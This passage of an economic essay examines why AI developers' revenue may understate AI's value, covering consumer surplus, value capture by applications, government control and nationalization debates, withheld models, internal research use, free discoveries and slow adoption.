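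Google is a frontier developer, so this income means that frontier developers earn more from AI than they report as AI sales. Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, reduces OpenAI's sales. MediaPost reports that Microsoft has made at least $6 billion from Copilot-branded applications, which run partly on OpenAI models that Microsoft uses for free. Sharing revenue with Microsoft also reduces OpenAI's profit. OpenAI used to pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and it will continue to share revenue until 2030, with total payments possibly capped at $38 billion.

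Other software companies have to pay for the models they use. About a dozen large ones, including Salesforce and ServiceNow, are together on course to sell billions of dollars of AI features a year, and are also major customers of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Platforms can also include AI in a product at no extra charge to keep customers from leaving. A developer that sells a similar assistant for $20 a month then has to compete with one that seems free. Users benefit, and neither company records much AI revenue.

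### What users gain beyond what they pay

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they paid. It can be very large for chatbots, because most people use them for free. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimated it by asking American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for money. The analysis covered 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value per user.

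That average was $124.50 a month in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. Over twelve months and about 115 million adult users, it comes to a surplus of $172 billion a year. The latest estimate, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. The average value per user fell slightly after March, so the growth since then came from new users.

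A minority of users account for most of the total. In March the median user would have given up chatbots for $11.48 a month, less than the price of a basic subscription, while 12% refused even $500. The calculation caps each person's value at $500, so it may be too low for that 12%. It could also be too high, because nobody in the survey had to act on their answer. People tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, so developers couldn't collect $183 billion by charging for what is now free.

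Competition would stop AI developers from collecting most of the value that users get from chatbots. The survey asked about losing every AI tool at once, but someone who loses only ChatGPT can switch to Gemini or Claude. Respondents used 2.6 products on average, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A user might therefore value chatbots at hundreds of dollars a month and still refuse to pay $30 for any one of them.

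Users' share of the gain is harder to estimate than the surplus. Collis put it at about 93% for 2024, based on a surplus of $97 billion and American revenue of about $7 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their 2026 surplus of $183 billion with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion, but that revenue figure is a forecast for 2025 and is now much too low. Consumers supply less than half of OpenAI's revenue, or under $25 billion a year at its September run rate. Anthropic's subscriptions would add about $14 billion a year if they made up the same 21% of sales in the third quarter as in the first nine months. Even if the combined $39 billion came entirely from Americans, users' share would still be 82%. This rough estimate leaves out Google and Microsoft, but it also counts foreign customers and some workplace subscriptions, so the real share is probably higher.

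The survey misses much of what businesses gain and later pass on to customers. When an accounting firm halves the time it needs for a tax return, it can keep the saving as profit for a while. Once other firms do the same, fees drop and clients benefit, much as Nordhaus found for earlier innovations.

### Evidence that developers are keeping more

Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, argues that models will become commodities and that lasting value will go to the applications people use. In mid-2026, however, two model developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were taking a growing share of AI start-ups' revenue. MediaPost reports that 34 AI start-ups had annualized revenue of nearly $80 billion, 112% more than six months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic's share was about 89%, up 4.5 percentage points. These figures imply that the other 32 companies' revenue grew by about half, to nearly $9 billion,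 while OpenAI and Anthropic's more than doubled.

The data exclude public companies such as Google and Microsoft, which probably receive much of the income from applications. OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals also include money that they share with partners. But the data overstate the application companies' share by counting some revenue twice. If Cursor takes $100 from a customer and pays $80 of it to Anthropic, the data count $180 of revenue, $100 of it Cursor's. Counting only what each company kept after paying for models would put the application companies' share below 11%.

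Developers also own some of the most popular applications. OpenAI sells ChatGPT directly to users, as Anthropic does with its coding tool, Claude Code, so no other company takes a cut for the software. Digital Applied (2026), citing Ramp's spending data, reports that Cursor's market share fell from about 41% in June 2025 to 26% in May 2026, even though its sales were growing rapidly. Over that period, Cursor was buying models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with their coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. A developer can sell its own tool at a price that a competitor paying list prices for tokens can't match.

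Teece advised inventors whose work is easy to copy to secure the complementary assets themselves, and AI developers are doing so. OpenAI has created a subsidiary, backed by $4 billion, whose engineers work inside customers' companies and adapt AI to how each one operates. If this succeeds, OpenAI will earn money from software and services as well as tokens, and cheaper models will threaten it less.

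### Facts that would show where the gains are going

The most useful figures to watch are application companies' gross margins and the share of their revenue that they spend on frontier models. If margins rise while that share falls, value is moving to applications. Rising margins alone would be weaker evidence, because price cuts by developers could also cause them. A fall in OpenAI and Anthropic's 89% share of start-up revenue would also suggest a move toward applications, unless it came from a change in how the two companies report partner sales.

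A price increase would be the best test of how much of the consumer surplus developers could claim. If ChatGPT or Claude raised its subscription price by half and kept nearly all its subscribers, developers could claim much more of the surplus than they do now. Users would still keep most of it if subscribers left for a free rival instead. Developers could also earn more from advertising without raising prices, so consumer revenue per user is a better measure than subscription revenue.

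Platforms' gains are the hardest to track because neither Google nor Meta has to report separately how much advertising income AI brings in. Controlled trials comparing sales with and without AI features would be the best evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

Grok Build may soon provide a more direct test. If OpenAI ends the tool's access to its models and most programmers stay, the tool matters more to them than OpenAI's models. If they leave for Codex or Claude Code, the models matter more.

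## Government ownership and control

Governments can also decide what a developer sells, to whom and at what price. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July and earned nothing during that time, though it was as capable as before.

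Other forms of control leave revenue alone or even raise it, through large contracts or protection from competitors.

### What each form of control does to revenue

Under full nationalization, the government takes over the whole company. The US Constitution requires it to pay for private property it takes, so shareholders would get one payment in place of future profits. If the government continued to sell access to the models, the income would appear in public accounts. If it kept the models for its own use, there would be no sales to record, although the same staff might still be running the same models.

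A government could instead run a project itself and pay companies their costs plus a fee. If a developer spends $50 billion a year on such a project and the fee is 7%, it books $53.5 billion in revenue, more than OpenAI's run rate at the end of November, and keeps $3.5 billion. The fee can be much smaller. DuPont built the Manhattan Project's plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus one dollar. Such revenue reflects the cost of the work, which may be far from its value. If engineers halve the cost of the same work, the developer's revenue halves too.

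Compelled supply means a company must accept the government's orders. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill certain orders before all others. Suppose a developer sells 50 trillion tokens a month, all it has capacity for, at $5 per million. If the government claims a fifth of that capacity and pays $2 per million, monthly revenue drops from $250 million to $220 million. If the developer had enough idle machines to fill the order, its monthly revenue would instead rise by $20 million. The blogger jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the act to change Anthropic's terms of service, though it is unclear how the act could have applied.

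Like any other price cut, a price cap lowers revenue when the price elasticity of demand is below one, or when the developer lacks the capacity to serve more customers. But governments that regulate prices often keep competitors out as well. American regulators long set telephone rates to cover the phone company's costs plus a reasonable return. A developer under such rules might earn more than one that competes with open-weight models.

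Bans on sales take customers away from developers, though the June order probably cost Anthropic little. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day that quarter, and a month after Fable's release, businesses on Ramp's platform were spending 11.4% of their Anthropic token budget on it. If that share had applied to all of Anthropic's revenue, 18 days without Fable would have put about $260 million at risk, or 2% of the quarter's sales. The actual loss was probably lower, because many customers could use an older Claude model. A lasting ban would cost more. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of American rules against serving customers linked to China, and of retaliatory Chinese limits on American models.

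A ban can also help developers if it applies to their competitors. In August 2026, open-weight models accounted for 14% of spending on Vercel. If a ban on these models had moved all of that money to closed models, closed developers' sales there would have risen by 16%. But closed tokens cost nearly eight times as much on average, so the same budgets would have bought much less AI, and the economy would have gained less.

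A state equity stake changes who owns the profits but does not directly affect revenue. In August 2025, for example, the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. A government with shares in a developer has a reason to give it contracts and to hesitate to cap its prices.

Compulsory licensing requires a company to let others use its technology, free or for a set fee. For a model developer, this would have much the same effect as a rival publishing an equally good open-weight model.

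### The AT&T decree of 1956

The telephone industry offers an unusually well-measured case of compulsory licensing. AT&T, also known as the Bell System, owned most of America's telephone network, as well as the equipment maker Western Electric and the research center Bell Labs. In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T for shutting other manufacturers out of the telephone equipment market, since Bell's phone companies bought mainly from Western Electric. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T.

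The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, it had to license its existing patents for free to nearly any American company that asked, and later patents for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues estimated the decree's effect on later inventions in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). The decree covered 7,820 patents, including those on the transistor. New patents cite the earlier ones they build on, so citations give a rough count of later inventions. The researchers compared Bell's patents with others from the same year and field that had collected as many citations before the lawsuit. In the first five years after the decree, other companies cited Bell's patents about 17% more than the comparison would predict.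 Most of the increase came from young and small companies.

All of the measurable increase came from outside telecommunications. Inside the industry, a small manufacturer could now use Bell's patents but still couldn't sell to Bell's phone companies. This fits well with Teece's argument about complementary assets, because free technology was of little use to companies that couldn't reach customers. However, citations don't measure money, and the rule that kept AT&T out of other industries may have encouraged some of the newcomers.

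AT&T could license its patents for free because it made its money from telephone service. A frontier developer sells access to the technology itself, so free licensing would hurt it far more. The developer would also have to hand over its models' weights, because they are secret, whereas a patent publicly describes the invention.

A developer's loss would depend heavily on whether the order covered future models. In 1956 a new patent lasted 17 years, so a free license to existing patents was worth a great deal. Open-weight rivals match a new AI model in four to ten months, so an order covering only existing models would cost a developer at most those months of premium-priced sales. An order covering every future model would remove most of the commercial reason to train new ones.

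### Forecasts of a government takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government takeover in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. He reasoned that such systems would decide the military balance between countries, so no government would leave them to a start-up. He also thought that private companies could not protect their models from foreign spies, and that a dangerous technology needed a proper chain of command. He didn't think the government had to seize the companies, and compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with defense contractors such as Boeing. Under that arrangement, developers might have enormous revenue, mostly from the government.

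Cheng and Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, replied in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that a single project was unlikely. They argued that frontier AI, with over $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, was unlike nuclear research or any industry that a government has nationalized. They expected officials to gain influence gradually, through many separate policies. Replying to a reader, one of them added that the government could control uses such as cybersecurity and weapons while owning little or none of the companies and leaving commercial uses relatively free. A developer would then keep most of its revenue.

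Events in 2026 look more like Cheng and Katzke's forecast, since the US government has restricted particular models and customers without taking over a company. But gradual involvement could also be the start of what Aschenbrenner described, and the dates he predicted haven't passed.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought considered whether merging the leading efforts would be wise. A single project could keep its security staff in one place, but it would be a more attractive target for spies, and it might slow the race with China or speed it up. Forethought leaned against the idea, mainly because one project would concentrate too much power. The effect on revenue would depend on whether the government let the project sell to the public. If it did, the project could charge far more than today's competing developers can.

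Writers who returned to the subject in 2026 mostly doubt that a government will simply seize a company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, considers a seizure unlikely in most democracies and expects control to begin with measures such as equity stakes, subsidies and export controls. R Street, a free-market think tank, points out that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control. Many of those calls came to nothing, but Congress gave the government a monopoly on nuclear materials in 1946.

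Jhallard's essay identifies tacit knowledge, the know-how that people never write down, as a practical obstacle to government seizure. A government can seize a model's weights and the machines that run it, but it can't easily force researchers to keep producing good ideas. Without new ideas, the seized model would lose its lead within a year at the current pace. This obstacle may be shrinking. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. A government that seized those models would also gain some of the ability to continue that research.

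Low revenue could lead to state ownership. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that if investors gave up on the companies, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. They point to the short time developers have to recover their training costs. The US government similarly combined several bankrupt railroads into a company called Conrail in 1976, then sold it to investors in 1987. The trains kept running after their former owners had failed, and AI development could likewise continue after its developers ran out of money.

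### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude models have run on the US government's classified networks since June 2024, and the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes their dispute over the terms of use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

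In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security. Anthropic said the government had never publicly applied this label to an American company. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026).

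The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from performing certain national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

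The prospectus describes the dispute as a threat to sales. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes a warning of "material revenue losses or business disruptions." Nolan adds that customers may delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

So far the damage is hard to find in Anthropic's accounts. The $200 million contract equals about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, argued that the label restricts customers only when they use Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third, and the label was in place for nearly all of that time, though sales might have grown faster without the dispute. The publicity may have attracted consumers. Booth reports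 that on 28 February, a day after the dispute became public, Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app on Apple's American ranking.

### Orders, requests and voluntary commitments

The June export order was legally binding, and the government lifted it after 18 days. Before lifting the order on Fable, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations, so officials were in effect helping to choose a private company's customers for that model. Anthropic has since said that it will give officials earlier access to any model that substantially advances capabilities relevant to national security.

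In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request (Axios, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*). The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had good reason to take it seriously because it came within two weeks of an order that had shut down a competitor's best models.

An executive order of 2 June set up a process for developers to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Newsday reports that participation is voluntary. The review framework behind the process was still confidential in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it.

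On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal safety controls, audits and board oversight. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

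The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies have now accepted. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when each company also aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force.

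| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on developers' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Claude in Pentagon work | Binding; courts disagree about the two designations | Lower for Anthropic, higher for its rivals |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding in June, since lifted | Lost sales for 18 days |
| Early government access to new models | Voluntary | Possible delays to launches |
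| White House accord | Voluntary | Little direct effect; some added costs |
| Legal force for the accord | Under consideration | Depends on what the law requires |
| Nationalization | Proposed by outside commentators | Private revenue ends or becomes public income |

None of the measures in force sets a developer's prices or transfers ownership. In 2026, US government control affects developers' revenue mainly by influencing when they launch products and which customers they sell to.

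### China's direction of its AI companies

The Chinese government has more legal power over its developers than Washington has over American ones, but it doesn't own most of them either. Since August 2023, rules on generative AI have required companies to complete a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. In 2021, a state fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The stake was too small to matter financially, but it came with the right to appoint a director.

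Governments sometimes direct developers by pressuring them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the developer DeepSeek to train a model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Repeated technical failures delayed the model, so pursuing a national goal probably lost DeepSeek some sales.

Other policies increase demand. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a goal of over 70% adoption for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, though no law obliges companies to meet it. Chinese developers also face little competition at home from OpenAI or Anthropic, neither of which offers its services there. But they compete fiercely with one another, and the low prices of their open-weight models suggest that protection from foreign rivals hasn't made their products expensive.

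The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that full state control in either country depends on how its leaders see the risks and on future leaps in AI capability. American limits on chips give Beijing another reason to intervene, because it can decide which companies get the scarce supply.

### State use that commercial accounts would miss

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security says the Pentagon agreed with eight AI companies in May 2026 to put their technology on classified networks. A developer can report income from such a contract without revealing what its model does. If an agency pays a flat $500 million a year to run a model on its own machines, the developer's revenue is the same whether the model answers a few questions a day or does the work of 10,000 analysts who would cost $2 billion a year.

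National statistics would also omit much of the gain. Statisticians value most government services at what they cost to provide, because nobody buys them in a market. If an intelligence agency did twice as much work on the same budget, its measured output would not change.

If a government trained its own models in secret, they would generate no sales. Judging by revenue, AI could then appear to have stalled even while the state was using the most capable systems. A government could hide a model that breaks codes or plans military operations, but it could not hide AI that transformed farms, factories and hospitals.

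Outsiders could still find traces of a secret project in chip orders, electricity use or the disappearance of well-known researchers from public work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

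## Capability that is withheld, used internally or adopted slowly

Private developers keep some capability off the market too. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers were working with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not sell it to the public. Revenue includes only what customers pay for, so it also leaves out the work that models do for their own developer, discoveries that anyone can use for free, and abilities that customers aren't yet organized to use.

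### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare, as Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. But Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, so the restriction also kept its other abilities off the market. According to WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*, it scored 97.6% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Opus 4.6 was two months old at the time.

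Anthropic let selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to secure their own software through a program called Project Glasswing. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists 12 founding organizations and about 40 operators of critical infrastructure. It puts the partner price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.7. Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so much of the use may have been free.

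In the program's first weeks, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Even if partners had already spent all their credits, each flaw would have cost less than $10,000 to find on average. Everyone who uses the repaired software benefits, but almost none of them pay Anthropic for it. It is less clear how much of this required the new model. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an uncertain practical gain in finding them.

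Anthropic had no plans to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but said it wanted users to have models of the same class eventually. The first, Fable 5, went on sale on 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* reports that by September, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, declines risky requests about hacking and the life sciences or hands them to an Opus model. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to vetted organizations. Anthropic now withholds only certain uses of its best public model, so it gives up far fewer sales than it did by withholding a whole model.

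Anthropic probably lost little by waiting nine weeks. Even if a similar model had brought in as large a share of revenue as Fable did on Ramp's platform a month after its launch, Anthropic would have missed at most about $900 million in sales, or 8% of the quarter's revenue. A developer short of chips also loses less by holding back a model it couldn't have run for everyone. Rivals cannot distill a model they have no access to, so waiting may have shortened Anthropic's lead by less than nine weeks.

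Anthropic's legal structure would let it wait longer before releasing a model. In its Form S-1, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust with no financial stake can appoint a majority of the directors, and after the share sale the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders would therefore struggle to force a release. Anthropic's spending commitments constrain it more, because it needs sales to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy.

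### Models that work for their own developer

Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI do the research that produces better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. When Claude writes code for Anthropic, no customer pays for it, so the work improves the company's finances only later, through better models or lower costs.

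Anthropic's staff already use its models heavily. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In March, 130 research staff estimated their output with Mythos Preview relative to working without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

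Anthropic's models have improved fastest at research tasks with a clear goal. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance lost to weak supervision, using about $18,000 of computing power, while two human researchers recovered 23%. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

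Chips used for research can't serve customers at the same time. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 to serve customers, earning $10,000 per chip each month. It uses the other 40,000 for research, which produces a better model every 12 months. Each new model lets the developer earn 50% more per chip. If the developer moves 20,000 chips from serving customers to research, and research speeds up in proportion, new models arrive every 8 months.

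| Months | Monthly revenue with 60,000 chips for customers | Monthly revenue with 40,000 chips for customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | $600 million (first model) | $400 million (first model) |
| 9–12 | $600 million (first model) | $600 million (second model) |
| 13–16 | $900 million (second model) | $600 million (second model) |
| 17–24 | $900 million (second model) | $900 million (third model) |
| 25–32 | $1,350 million (third model) | $1,350 million (fourth model) |
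| 33–36 | $1,350 million (third model) | $2,025 million (fifth model) |

The developer that favors research always has a model at least as good, but its monthly revenue doesn't pull ahead until month 33, and its total sales since the start don't catch up until month 41. An outsider who judged the two strategies by revenue would pick the wrong one as technically ahead for nearly three years.

The result depends on how much the extra chips speed up research. If a new model arrived every 11 months instead of every 8, monthly revenue wouldn't exceed what it would have been without moving the chips for nearly twelve years. Moving the chips also wouldn't reduce revenue at first if customers had no use for them.

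Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* quotes Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, on the same trade-off. He estimates that Anthropic could earn billions of dollars more in revenue if its employees stopped using its models. This is plausible given the filing, which shows that Anthropic earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that rate, moving $500 million of internal use to customers would have brought in over $3 billion. Anthropic would need to find enough extra customers at current prices, which is doubtful for larger amounts.

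A developer that automated most of its research might find its chips more valuable for research than for serving customers, and sell as little as its finances allowed. This is the most extreme way internal use could keep revenue low despite high capability. Evidence on whether AI can do such research is mixed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that when they first tested frontier agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and tasks whose results aren't.

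In practice, a developer cannot stop selling unless someone else pays for its chips. Anthropic already spends most of its computing budget on research, but its revenue rose steeply in the first half of 2026. Internal use could hold revenue down for years only if developers kept raising the share of their chips used for research and investors kept covering the cost.

### Discoveries that anyone can use

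On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solve or make progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. Anyone can read the proofs, check them and build on them for free.

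Proofs are hard to sell. One person's use of a theorem doesn't stop anyone else from using it, and American patents don't cover mathematical formulas. The economist Kenneth Arrow also pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they know it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

OpenAI could instead charge mathematicians for using the model, but the price would depend on the number of tokens rather than the importance of the result. If each of the 4,000 attempts had used $500 worth of tokens, which is a guess for illustration, sales would have totaled $2 million, about what OpenAI earns in 20 minutes.

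Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography have more immediate uses. Lattice cryptography is a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on work by an internal Claude model. One describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in its *Initial Assessment* that the attack doesn't break the American standards, and advised organizations to keep moving to the new encryption. Banks, browser makers and governments can act on that advice without paying Anthropic.

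In the formula R = V × p × m × s, p is close to zero for such results, because users pay for almost none of the gain. V is much less certain, because some theorems are never put to practical use and others are used only decades later. So although the October proofs are strong evidence of what the model could do, they are weak evidence that AI was already transforming the economy.

AI discoveries aren't always free, since companies can patent a drug or a new battery material, and an AI developer could ask for a share of the income. Free discoveries also need further work before they change daily life, and some of that work would use paid models. Still, if AI contributes most through basic research, free discoveries could account for a large part of the gap between AI's impact and its developers' earnings.

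### Electric motors and the slow rebuilding of factories

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the slow adoption of electricity to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. Inventors produced a practical light bulb in 1879, and the first central power stations followed within a few years. Yet by about 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, which draws on David's work. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of the same work, says the motors' share had reached about half by 1920.

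In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave every machine its own motor, a change that *The Productivity Paradox* dates to the 1910s and 1920s. They could then put machines wherever the work needed them, in single-story buildings that suited the old shafts badly. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that manufacturing productivity accelerated after the First World War. The new factories saved on buildings and equipment and raised output per worker.

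Slow adoption holds down developers' revenue only when organizations put off buying AI, or buy very little of it, until they have changed how they work. If a business buys every employee a chatbot subscription and changes nothing else, the developer earns revenue before most of the gain arrives, which is the opposite of decoupling. Similarly, power companies could charge factory owners for electricity long before they rebuilt their factories to take advantage of it.

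Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider advanced AI transformative. But they argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit the pace of its effects more than capability will. In medicine, their main example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want researchers to study how to shorten the trials, perhaps by simulating some tests on computers. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption lags decades behind invention where mistakes endanger people.

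AI could plausibly reduce such obstacles, although people who expect superintelligence to transform society soon go further and believe it would remove them. An AI agent can help rewrite a company's software and procedures, whereas an electric motor couldn't help design the factory around it. Many offices can also change how they work without a new building. Some delays would remain, however, since planning can't show whether a drug is safe after five years of use.

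Anthropic's engineers show how fast a company can reorganize around AI when conditions are very favorable. Claude went from writing a few percent of the company's code to over 80% in about fifteen months. People struggled to review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so Anthropic added an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change. Anthropic's tests suggest that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Most companies will probably take longer to reorganize, because few have staff as skilled with AI or as keen to use it.

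According to Parekh's figures, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about thirtyfold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so adoption probably doesn't take decades everywhere. But that growth came largely from programmers, whose work is already digital and often easy to test. The typical business on Ramp's platform still spends very little on AI. Adoption could therefore be rapid in software and still be very slow in hospitals. Even in software, some steps lag. Glasswing's partners, for example, found flaws faster than anyone could repair them.

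### When a delay becomes a lasting loss

A constant delay between finishing a model and selling it lowers revenue at any given time but doesn't change its growth rate. If revenue triples every year, a two-month delay makes it about 17% lower on any date. The revenue of a developer that waited nine weeks to sell each new model would therefore still be a fairly good, though slightly late, indicator of progress.

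Decoupling would last if the delay between developing models and selling them kept growing. If it grew by six months every year, the models on sale would improve at half the pace of those in the laboratory. If it grew by twelve months a year, customers would never get anything better, however fast research advanced. The delay could keep growing if developers couldn't find safeguards for dangerous new abilities, or if they decided to reserve their best models for research. The time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 doesn't suggest such a trend, but one case can't rule it out.

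Slow adoption can also make a developer lose revenue permanently, because rivals catch up while customers prepare. If a hospital group needs three years to rebuild its records and procedures around an ability that a frontier model first offers today, open-weight models will probably have had that ability for more than two years by then. The hospitals can buy it for little more than the cost of running the model. Patients benefit three years late, and the developer that first created the ability earns almost nothing from the hospitals' use of it.

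Developers can still earn from slow customers by offering a better model when those customers are ready, provided that the work benefits from one. Programmers can try a new model within days of its release, so developers collect most of their premium before rivals catch up. If adoption spreads mainly to slower industries from now on, developers will receive a smaller share of the new gains.

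## OpenAI's missed revenue target in late 2026

OpenAI's sales stalled in the autumn of 2026 after one of the fastest periods of growth in business history. The company had revenue of about $28 million in 2022, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its annualized revenue to $1 billion in 2023. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August, according to You and Bye.

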